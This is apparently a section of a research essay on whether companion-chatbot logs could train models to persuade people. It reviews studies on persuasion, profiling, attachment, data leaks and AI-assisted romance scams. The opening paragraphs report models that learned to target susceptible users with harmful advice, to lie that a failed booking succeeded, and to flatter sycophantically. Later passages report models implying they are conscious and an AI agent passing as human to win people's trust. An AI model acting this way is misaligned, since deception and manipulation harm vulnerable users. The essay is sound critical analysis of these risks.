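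Companies can also record users' approval, but some people approve of replies that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Experiments on real people would have been costly and ethically difficult, so other language models played the users. In one scenario, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. The researchers designed some of these users to be gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and to approve when it encouraged the habit. The rest were independent and preferred honest advice. Background details hinted at which kind each user was.

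Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training used thousands of invented users, so the model had learned to recognise a type of person rather than particular individuals. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and carried over to other problems within the same scenario, and often to different scenarios. When one of these models wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

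Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely registered the change, and did not detect it at all when only 2% of users were susceptible. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some scenarios but backfired in a booking scenario. The model trained without the filter had learned to lie that a failed booking had gone through, while the one trained with it learned to talk users out of booking.

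Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the skill that premise 2 describes, because the model both infers what a stranger is like and acts on it. But Williams and colleagues decided in advance that gullible users would reward bad advice, so their results can't show how common such users are. The cues were also easier to spot than they would be in many real chats. On a real app, though, a user profile like Dana's might supply much the same information as the invented backgrounds.

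On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company described the model as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". It began withdrawing the update on April 28. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

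Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its formal tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Because the update combined several changes, the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't show that the model had become better at reading people, since a chatbot can flatter everyone in the same way. The model had learned something general about what people reward, which is much easier than identifying the few who will reward bad advice.

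### Training for warmth

A developer can also train a companion's manner directly, without using anyone's reactions. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

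On average, the warm models had an error rate 7.4 percentage points higher on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, apart from one small model's, so the training had not made them generally less capable. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

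For two of the models, the researchers repeated the training with replies rewritten to sound cold and blunt. These versions were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more so. The users' messages were the same in both training sets, so the difference in accuracy must have come from the replies. This matters for premise 2 because a model fine-tuned this way on confessions mostly learns how to answer them, and the developer decides what a good answer looks like. People tend to assume that the model learns from the confessions themselves.

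Sycophancy also differs from the kind of persuasion people worry about. A model that agrees with Dana's false belief has moved towards her position without changing her mind. It could still do harm by making her more certain, or by winning trust it could later use, but Ibrahim and colleagues tested what the models said, not how people reacted. If anything, warmth training seems to make a companion easier for its user to influence.

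### From predicting people to influencing them

Psychology provides better evidence that a model trained on human behaviour can learn something general. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned a large Llama model on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They described every experiment in ordinary language and trained the model, which they named Centaur, to predict what each participant would choose. They tested its predictions on participants and experiments it had not seen.

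The researchers scored predictions by how much probability the model had given to the choice each person actually made. If *pᵢ* is that probability for choice *i*, the score over *N* choices is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A lower score is better. Raising *e* to the power of minus the score turns it back into a typical probability, which is easier to read.

| What was new in the test | Llama before training | Centaur |
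|---|---|---|
| The participants only | 56% | 64% |
| The story around a familiar task (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 53% | 60% |
| The number of options in a gambling game | 54% | 66% |
| The whole subject (logical reasoning) | 15% | 19% |

Training helped in every case, even on subjects absent from Centaur's training data. What it learned also seems to be specific to people. In a set of economic games, it correctly predicted 64% of human responses, but only 35% of those from an artificial player designed to have matching statistics.

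Predicting a choice is different from changing it, but a model that predicts choices can easily be used to change them. The reward model in the British experiments also only made predictions, until the researchers used it to persuade people by choosing between replies. Anyone with a good enough model of how people will react could do the same.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur only on the parts of the text that recorded people's choices, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains a companion chatbot on the chatbot's replies and uses the person's messages only as context. A company that fine-tunes on Dana's chats in the usual way therefore isn't directly teaching its model to predict Dana. Training a reward model on her reactions does directly teach that model to predict how she will react, though perhaps only in one respect, such as whether she writes back.

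Centaur's data were also much tidier than companion logs. Each experiment offered a fixed set of options and recorded which one the person picked. In a companion chat, Dana can reply in any words, change the subject, or play a character who behaves nothing like her. So Centaur makes it plausible that a model could learn something general from companion users, but it doesn't show how much a model could learn from such messy data.

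### Whether other text already teaches this

The main objection to premise 2 is that companion chats may add little to what models already learn from other text. That text includes novels that describe what characters think and feel, therapy manuals, and online forums where people describe their relationships, get advice from strangers, and sometimes come back to say what happened. A model has probably been trained on thousands of sentences like Dana's painful admission that she gives in when someone threatens to leave.

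There is good evidence for the objection. Before any training on psychology experiments, the Llama model behind Centaur predicted people's choices almost as well as the specialised models psychologists had built for each task (0.58 against 0.56, where lower is better). The British experiments suggest that models also become more persuasive with more general training, without needing intimate conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same simple training in conversation, and found that persuasion rose by 1.8 points with each tenfold increase in the computation used for general training.

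Models also represent persuasion internally without special training for it. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, fed conversations to a small general-purpose Llama model and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the numbers it computed while processing them. After training on only about a hundred invented examples of each kind, the probes could detect whether a listener was being persuaded, the listener's personality, and whether the speaker was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. The probes also worked to some extent on real conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity.

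After a person refused to donate but added a cheerful "Have a nice day!", one probe wrongly classified the remark as a sign of persuasion. Another seemed to misclassify a request for more information as disagreeableness. The information in the model was therefore rough, and its presence doesn't mean that the model would use it to persuade anyone. But it suggests that ordinary text supplies at least the beginnings of an ability to read people, which further training could improve or put to use.

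Further training did help, which counts against the objection. GPT-4o had already learned from an enormous amount of text, but Hackenburg and colleagues made it useful for selecting persuasive replies by training it as a reward model on 56,283 conversations with measured outcomes. Centaur improved on a model already trained on much of the same kind of material. Novels and forums contain plenty of advice about people, but they rarely record how one person responded to each of several hundred messages from a machine. Companion logs do, and Chai's gains kept growing as it added more of them.

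But the conversations do not have to be intimate for this to work. Hackenburg and colleagues used discussions of public policy, and Binz and colleagues used laboratory games. A developer who wanted a persuasive model could pay people to take part in experiments and measure directly whether they changed their minds. Companion logs would have to offer something these sources lack. The obvious candidates are their enormous volume and their record of people who are lonely, jealous or afraid over months. Those are valuable for influencing people in the same state, but perhaps much less so for selling insurance or winning votes.

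None of these experiments measures that extra value, because none compares the persuasiveness of matched models trained with and without companion chats. Chai came closest by running the same chatbot with and without a reward model built from companion users' reactions, but it measured how long people talked and whether they returned. Ibrahim and colleagues matched their warm and cold models carefully, but trained both on the same conversations. A proper comparison would also need to train the model without companion chats on an equal amount of ordinary chat, so that any difference came from the intimacy of the material and not its quantity. A developer who measures whether people change their minds can train a model to persuade, which supports the part of premise 3 that concerns training. Premise 2 is plausible for companies that train on their users' reactions and much weaker for those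 that only imitate good replies, but none of these experiments shows that the intimacy of the conversations makes the difference in either case.

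## How much knowing the person adds to persuasion

A companion app can hold months of notes about a user's fears, habits and relationships. Those notes are useful to a persuader only if they make a model more persuasive than it would be without them. That is hard to do, because models have become very good at persuading strangers.

### Persuading strangers

Until recently, models and people seemed about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference. The search for studies ended in May 2025, though, and in several of them participants only read a short text by GPT-3.

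Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested recent models against much stronger opponents. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The first three were about British policies and used the same before-and-after ratings and neutral control chats as the British experiments of 2025. Participants exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and were not told whether it was a person or a model.

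All the human persuaders except the randomly chosen adults competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some had come through a tournament that began with 1,154 people. The 56 debaters included four world champions, chose the issues by vote, and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The models followed instructions to rely on facts.

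| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen adults | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours using a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Limiting the AI's length and speed had a much larger effect. A model normally answered with 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held models to the debaters' length and pace, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over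 the coached debaters disappeared.

So the models seem to have won by supplying more information, with no special insight into the listener. The conversations with human persuaders also suggest this. In 71% of them, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the factual ones. This is weaker evidence because the persuaders chose their own approach.

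When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A companion that talks to someone every day would depend less on any one conversation having a lasting effect.

Getting people to act may require something other than facts. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity, and Claude had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. Compared with the control group, Claude raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

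*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Across two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked for about seven minutes with either a model that tried to get them to sign or one that discussed a neutral topic. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

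In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies. Giving general facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising the share of people who signed by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, but with only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation.

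Exploratory analysis suggested that the models changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, but gained signatures mainly from those who already did. If Dana already half wants to lend her boyfriend money, she needs encouragement more than an argument. Experiments on policy opinions may therefore underestimate how useful it is to know someone, because they measure the outcome for which facts matter most.

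The researchers paid participants in both sets of experiments. A campaign or company would first have to get people to sit through the conversation, but users of a companion app already talk to it by choice.

### What a profile adds

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), provides the best-known evidence that personal information helps. In short online debates, 900 participants faced either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic demographic details about them. The odds that a participant's agreement increased were about 82% higher against GPT-4 with these details than against a human. The corresponding increase in probability is smaller. If 40% of people agree more after debating a person, 82% higher odds would bring the figure to about 55%.

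*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) cites this 82% result as evidence that personalisation is powerful. But the result compares GPT-4 with personal details to a human opponent without them, so it doesn't measure how much the details added. They probably helped, because GPT-4 was less effective without them.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) points out similar problems in other studies. Lin and colleagues ran three experiments on political persuasion, and an analysis after the fact ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment compared tailored answers with untailored ones and found no significant difference. In the conspiracy-theory experiment by Costello and colleagues, everyone in the treatment group had a personalised conversation, so there was no untailored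 version to compare. The large British experiments of 2025 compared the two directly and found that personalisation had a benefit of only 0.43 points.

Yazan and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 407 British participants. In the scenario, a fictional city was deciding how much money to set aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants read an expert assessment, then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant gave everyone the same arguments, but for some participants it explained them in terms of the person's work, studies or hobbies, and for some it added greetings, praise and emojis.

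The plain assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone and warmth alone each reduced this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, while an assistant with both lowered confidence about as much as the plain one. Neither tailoring nor warmth, alone or together, detectably affected what people decided. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

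The tailoring was crude, though. The assistant announced that it would explain things "based on your background", then drew analogies to people's hobbies, which have no bearing on flood barriers. The analogies also made each answer about 21 words longer without adding to the argument. Once the researchers allowed for length and readability, the separate effects of tailoring and warmth were no longer significant. The experiment is good evidence against mentioning people's hobbies, but weaker evidence about using a fear that bears directly on the decision.

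*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals. Appeals tailored to the reader raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. An inaccurate profile can therefore harm a persuader's chances.

Research on advertising has often compared AI with human writers, which doesn't show whether a personalised advertisement beats a generic one. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) showed 400 people advertisements written for readers high in openness or neuroticism, two standard personality traits. Participants preferred the model's version to a human expert's 51.1% of the time, which is a tie. Another 800 people saw advertisements based on general appeals, such as expert authority or popularity, and preferred the model's version 59.1% of the time.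 Both results measure which advertisement people liked, not whether they would buy the product. The paper cites four earlier studies by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to readers' psychological profiles outperformed unmatched ones.

The choice of outcome is also a problem in conversation studies. Eder and colleagues had 1,000 people discuss a topic such as space exploration with a GPT-5 model that took a position for or against and behaved like an extrovert or an introvert. People rated the model as more persuasive, trustworthy and warm when it shared their opinion. A matching personality made little or no difference, and introverts trusted the introverted version less. But someone who already agrees can't be persuaded much further, so a high rating for persuasiveness needn't mean the model changed anyone's mind.

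### Richer and more immediate information

Demographic details, hobbies and one or two personality traits make a thin profile compared with a companion's record. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a record closer to a companion's, using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark replies that change their minds. For each post, the researchers collected the poster's earlier Reddit posts and comments, 784 on average. They trained a system to pick out the material relevant to the topic. For a post about healthcare, it might look for signs of how much the poster valued individual choice. The system then summarised this material for another model, which predicted whether a given reply would change the poster's mind.

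A useful measure is how often the predicting model scores a reply that worked above one that failed, where guessing would achieve 50%. A large Llama model managed 65% without any history and 68% with the summary. GPT-4o mini did no better with the summary than without it. The researchers emphasise a different measure, F1, which rose from 33% to 47% on the large Llama model. F1 also depends on how readily a model predicts success, so it can improve even if the model gets little better at distinguishing replies that worked from those that failed. Some general-purpose methods of summarising a person's history performed slightly worse than using no history.

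Having hundreds of a person's past Reddit comments made their reactions only slightly easier to predict. Public comments may reveal less than confessions to a companion, and the forum attracts people who enjoy arguing, but this is still the closest thing to a test of how much a long record helps.

Knowing how someone feels at the moment may add more to persuasion than knowing their background. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets talked with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on changes in their heart rate and pupil size. Before they knew this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Over the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without.

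These effects are much larger than those of most written profiles, but the sample was tiny. The chatbot was told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone only when it had the data, so some of the benefit may have come from those instructions, especially as these conversations contained fewer questions and more plain statements. The researchers also didn't test whether the chatbot inferred people's emotions correctly. Companion apps don't usually measure pupils, but they can get a similar clue from a user who writes in distress at two in the morning.

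### Inferring traits from conversation

A model using a general skill on strangers would have to infer from ordinary conversation the kind of thing Dana told her companion outright. Most research on this kind of inference covers the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on transcripts of interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. It compared the models' personality estimates with the participants' answers to a ten-question personality test. The highest correlation with any answer was 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites somewhat higher correlations for written text, between about 0.25 and 0.40.

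If both a trait and the model's estimate of it follow a bell curve, a correlation of *r* gives the chance that the model places someone on the correct side of the average:

$$P(\text{correct side}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Estimates with a correlation of 0.27 identify the right personality 59% of the time, and those with a correlation of 0.40 do so 63% of the time. If a message matched to the wrong personality loses as much as one matched to the right personality gains, a persuader using the weaker estimates would gain 59% of the time and lose 41% of the time. The net benefit would be about a sixth of what perfect knowledge would bring.

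Better methods and newer models could improve on this. *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) found that GPT-4o estimated traits more accurately if it first predicted the person's answers to the questionnaire. The questionnaire is also short and imprecise, which lowers the correlation even when the guess is good. But more text doesn't always help. In the interview study, excerpts of about 1,000 tokens produced the best correlations, ahead of full transcripts.

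Broad traits are probably the wrong thing for a companion to infer. Dana has already said that she yields to threats of separation, and a high neuroticism score wouldn't reveal that. The poor results are a bigger problem for the claim that a general skill carries over to people who have confided nothing. That skill would have to rely on specific signals in their writing, and the personality studies don't show how well a model can detect those.

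### Relationships that last for weeks

In the persuasion trials with human experts, strangers talked for a few minutes, while an AI companion may talk to someone every day. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond differently to a persuader they already know and trust. Longer trials provide good evidence of attachment and reliance, but much less evidence of persuasion.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking" (showing personality, simulating emotion and expressing interest in the user). They also randomly assigned people to discuss emotional matters or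 British politics, and gave only some of the models access to earlier chats.

On 100-point scales, people who talked to relationship-seeking models felt 10.3 points more understood than those who talked to relationship-avoiding ones, and 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended. Their reliance on the model, which included acting on its advice, was 2.7 points higher. The subject of the conversation had a larger effect, with reliance 8.6 points higher among people who discussed emotional matters. Moderately friendly models produced more attachment than extremely friendly ones.

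Giving the model access to earlier chats made little difference, even though participants clearly noticed it. It moved their view of the model about 3 points from tool towards friend but mostly had no effect on the other outcomes. Even when the model had no memory, people rated relationship-seeking models 13 points more personalised, so a friendly manner can evidently make people feel known without any knowledge of them.

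After a month with relationship-seeking models, people's belief that AI is actually conscious had risen by 4.9 points. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no such effect a month later. The models implied that they were conscious by simulating emotion and claiming to have lived experience, and repeated contact apparently made this more convincing. The result doesn't show that a companion could change a user's vote in the same way.

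A second trial also found that people can come to feel understood by a model that keeps no information about them between sessions. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with one of three models every other day for three weeks or had no AI conversations. One model affirmed their views, one stayed neutral, and one challenged them. People felt increasingly understood by both the affirming and the neutral model, but the affirming model had the stronger effect. By the end, people were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

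Users of the affirming model also reported stronger intentions to follow its advice. This isn't clear evidence of persuasive power, because advice that endorses what people already think is easy to follow. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test whether the model could use users' goodwill to talk them into something they had opposed.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of personal information. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a model that had summaries of their earlier conversations, a profile based on a long questionnaire, or no personal information. How close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information, and the two kinds had different effects.

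These trials suggest that time and a friendly manner produce most of the rapport, and that a record of the user adds little. If so, stored confessions are less important, but a company could also build a close relationship with a new user without them. Attachment isn't inevitable, however. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

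Whether rapport built over weeks makes a model more persuasive is still largely unknown. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help. In the study, 770 Italians each argued with the same model about the same topic, such as climate change, once a week for four weeks, and reported after each session how far their opinion had changed. But all of them had the same kind of debate, with no comparison group that went without, and a weekly argument is not much like a friendship. A better test would give people a companion for a month, then have either that companion or an unfamiliar model try to persuade them of the same thing.

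### What an average can hide

Small average effects don't rule out large effects on a few people. Suppose that a profile allows a model to move 2% of its listeners by 20 points and makes no difference to the rest. The average effect is

$$0.02 \times 20 + 0.98 \times 0 = 0.4 \text{ points}$$

The 0.43 points in the British experiments is an average. An average of about that size could come from a trivial shift of 0.4 points in everyone or from a large change in 2% of people. Among a million users, the second case would mean that 20,000 people had changed their views a great deal.

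Most trials would miss the effect altogether. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of *d* points, using the usual threshold for statistical significance, a trial needs roughly this many people in each of two groups:

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of people's ratings. If *s* is 25 points, detecting a difference of 0.4 points takes about 61,000 people per group. If the researchers could identify the susceptible 2% beforehand, the difference to detect would be 20 points, and they would need only about 25 people per group. They would have to screen about 2,500 people to find those 50.

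A profile that barely improves the average message could still help a persuader decide whom to target, and companion conversations reveal unusually well who is lonely or afraid of being left. Williams and colleagues' training experiments showed that a model can learn to treat the susceptible 2% of users differently, but those users were simulated.

Some evidence suggests that real people also differ, at least in how attached they become. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of their participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they regard as a possible sign of dependence. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, it was about one more for every 11.

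Persuasion may work more evenly across groups. In the trials against human experts, the AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. But this result compares the AI with human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether a profile would have helped the AI more with some listeners than with others. To find out, researchers would need to identify people with a particular vulnerability, such as fear of abandonment, and randomly vary whether the model received that information. They could keep the risk low by having the model argue for something harmless, such as keeping a dental appointment.

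## From companion apps to influence operations and fraud

Premise 4 is that what a model learns from companion users carries over to other people and other purposes. An outsider who wanted to exploit this would first have to obtain at least one of four things a companion company has: the records of its users' conversations, the chatbot model, the reward data (replies labelled by how users reacted, plus any reward model trained on them), or the app itself, with an audience that trusts it. The records help someone influence Dana in particular. The model and the reward data might help influence people who have never opened the app. The app gives access to Dana and everyone else who uses it, whichever model it runs. A buyer could acquire all four at once, and the sale of Character.AI's platform has made that less hypothetical.

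### Conversation records

Careless security has already given outsiders access to companion records. Teiss' *AI girlfriend apps expose millions of private chats and images* reports that on 28 August 2025, researchers at Cybernews found an unprotected server belonging to the Hong Kong developer Imagime Interactive. It was streaming live private conversations from two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) notes that anyone who knew how to look for unprotected services could get in. More than 400,000 people had used the apps, and Fox News puts the leak at over 43 million messages and 600,000 images and videos.

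In March 2026, data from the sexual companion platform Cuties AI ended up on a public hacking forum. According to Have I Been Pwned's *Cuties AI Data Breach*, it included 144,000 email addresses and the prompts people had written to generate adult images, which blackmailers could easily use. General-purpose products have the same problem. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that the app Chat & Ask AI exposed hundreds of millions of messages, some of them about suicide.

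People also publish conversations on purpose. In 2023, volunteers associated with the Pygmalion chatbot project released PIPPA, a dataset of over a million messages from about 26,000 role-play sessions donated by Character.AI users. Most public collections are less useful for this purpose. *CompanionSim* (2026) notes that they consist mainly of single exchanges or short conversations, and that the user is often only testing what the chatbot will do.

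A government could compel a companion company to hand over its records, and may face few legal obstacles. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that a consultant built for Mali's state intelligence service, relying mainly on Anthropic's model Claude for engineering help. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards. At the operator's request, the consultant removed the warrant requirement from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number. The platform uses telephone records, but a companion company's records would presumably be no better protected in such a country.

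### The model and the reward data

An outsider could obtain a companion model by licensing it, stealing it or buying the company. They could also copy it through *distillation*, which means training a new model on its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. Anyone can open an account on a companion app and collect replies, so companion models could be distilled too. But distillation is a form of imitation, and imitation added almost nothing to models' persuasiveness in the British experiments of 2025, so a copy might reproduce a companion's manner without much of its ability to choose the right reply for a particular person.

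Reward data may be the easiest of the four to reuse. Chai's reward model worked on new users and on another chatbot, Pygmalion. It also contained no list of users, so a company could pass such a model on without disclosing anyone's record.

Leaks of ordinary chat logs can also supply reward data, because the logs show whether the user answered each reply. If the chatbots wrote half of the 43 million messages from Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, anyone who copied them all could have labelled about 21 million replies the way Chai did. Chai's gains were still growing at 24 million examples. There is no sign that anyone has tried using leaked logs this way.

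Premise 4 also requires the skill to carry over to new outcomes, though, and there is reason to doubt that it does. The reward model that kept Chai's users talking longest was the worst at bringing them back, and in the petition trials, facts changed opinions well but were the worst way to get signatures. If a skill trained for one outcome transfers poorly to a closely related one, a model trained to keep Dana chatting may be no better than any other at selling her insurance or changing her vote.

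Fraud could be an exception, because some frauds consist largely of keeping a lonely person talking.

### Romance scams with general-purpose models

In a romance-baiting scam, someone befriends or courts a stranger by text message for weeks, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Crime syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to write the messages. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level scammers, and five victims. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% worked on finding targets and winning their trust. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

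All 34 of the insiders whom the researchers asked about AI reported using ChatGPT every day. They used it to translate, polish messages and draft replies from the chat history. Their bosses had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. None of the insiders described a scam that ran from start to finish without people. Scams still used people mainly because trafficked workers cost less than a model.

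To test whether a model could build trust by itself, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers text with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent running mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners followed a similar plan of friendly, platonic conversation. The volunteers reported more trust in the AI overall (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time). The AI's lead was clearest in emotional trust, but it was not statistically significant on the scales for reliability and trust online.

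On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of them and the human partners with 18%, which works out at ten people against four. Everyone had both partners, so the only people who help to tell the partners apart are those who complied with one and not the other. If *b* people complied only with the AI and *c* only with the human, the standard exact test gives

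$$p = 2\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, then six people complied only with the AI, none complied only with the human, and *p* is 0.03. If none of those four complied with the AI, then ten people complied only with the AI, four complied only with the human, and *p* is 0.18, so chance could easily produce the difference. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some of the gap may also reflect which app people wanted.

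The human partners were university recruits, not professional scammers. They had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their regular work, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that a real syndicate would probably do better. The AI seems to have outperformed them partly because it was more attentive. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". Some briefly suspected it was an AI, but nearly all of them decided it was human. The compliance figures can't predict how many people a real scam would catch, because the study involved a week of friendly texting and a free app, while a real scam asks people to hand over their savings.

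Commercial filters did not help detect romance scams, in which the messages seem kind until someone mentions money. The researchers generated 250 romance-scam dialogues and ran them through three companies' moderation tools. One tool flagged 18.8% of the dialogues and the other two flagged 2% or less, but every flag was for something innocent, such as affectionate teasing misclassified as harassment. By contrast, the best of the three tools caught 97.6% of dialogues about fake tax demands.

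The study supports one part of premise 4, since a model's ability to be warm and attentive does seem useful for fraud. But Claude and ChatGPT are general-purpose models that the researchers didn't train on companion chats. The main objection to the premise is that if general-purpose models already suffice, a fraudster gains little from a companion-trained one.

Companion training could still lower costs. The insiders said that price held back automation, and a reward model can make a small, cheap model about as persuasive as a much larger one, at least on British politics. A syndicate running its own model would also avoid the risk of a company banning its accounts. However, it could get some of these benefits from any free model it can download, and nobody has measured how much companion training would add.

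### GoLaxy's profiles

The best-documented attempt to profile individuals for political influence relied on social media and was made by GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. GoLaxy is one of many private firms that have become part of China's system of censorship, surveillance and propaganda, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026). In *The GoLaxy Documents*, Vanderbilt University professors Goldstein and Benson published a leaked archive about the company's work.

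The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that, according to the 399 pages, GoLaxy collected millions of data points from social platforms, built psychological profiles from them, and used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run fake personas that could adapt to a particular target. The documents list dossiers on about 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 members of Congress. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) adds that they show campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

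GoLaxy has denied the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents, which were not yet public when it published *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Even if the documents are genuine, a company's description of its own product is weak evidence that the product works. GoLaxy's profiles also came from people's public posts, and such posts were of little help in predicting persuasion on Reddit.

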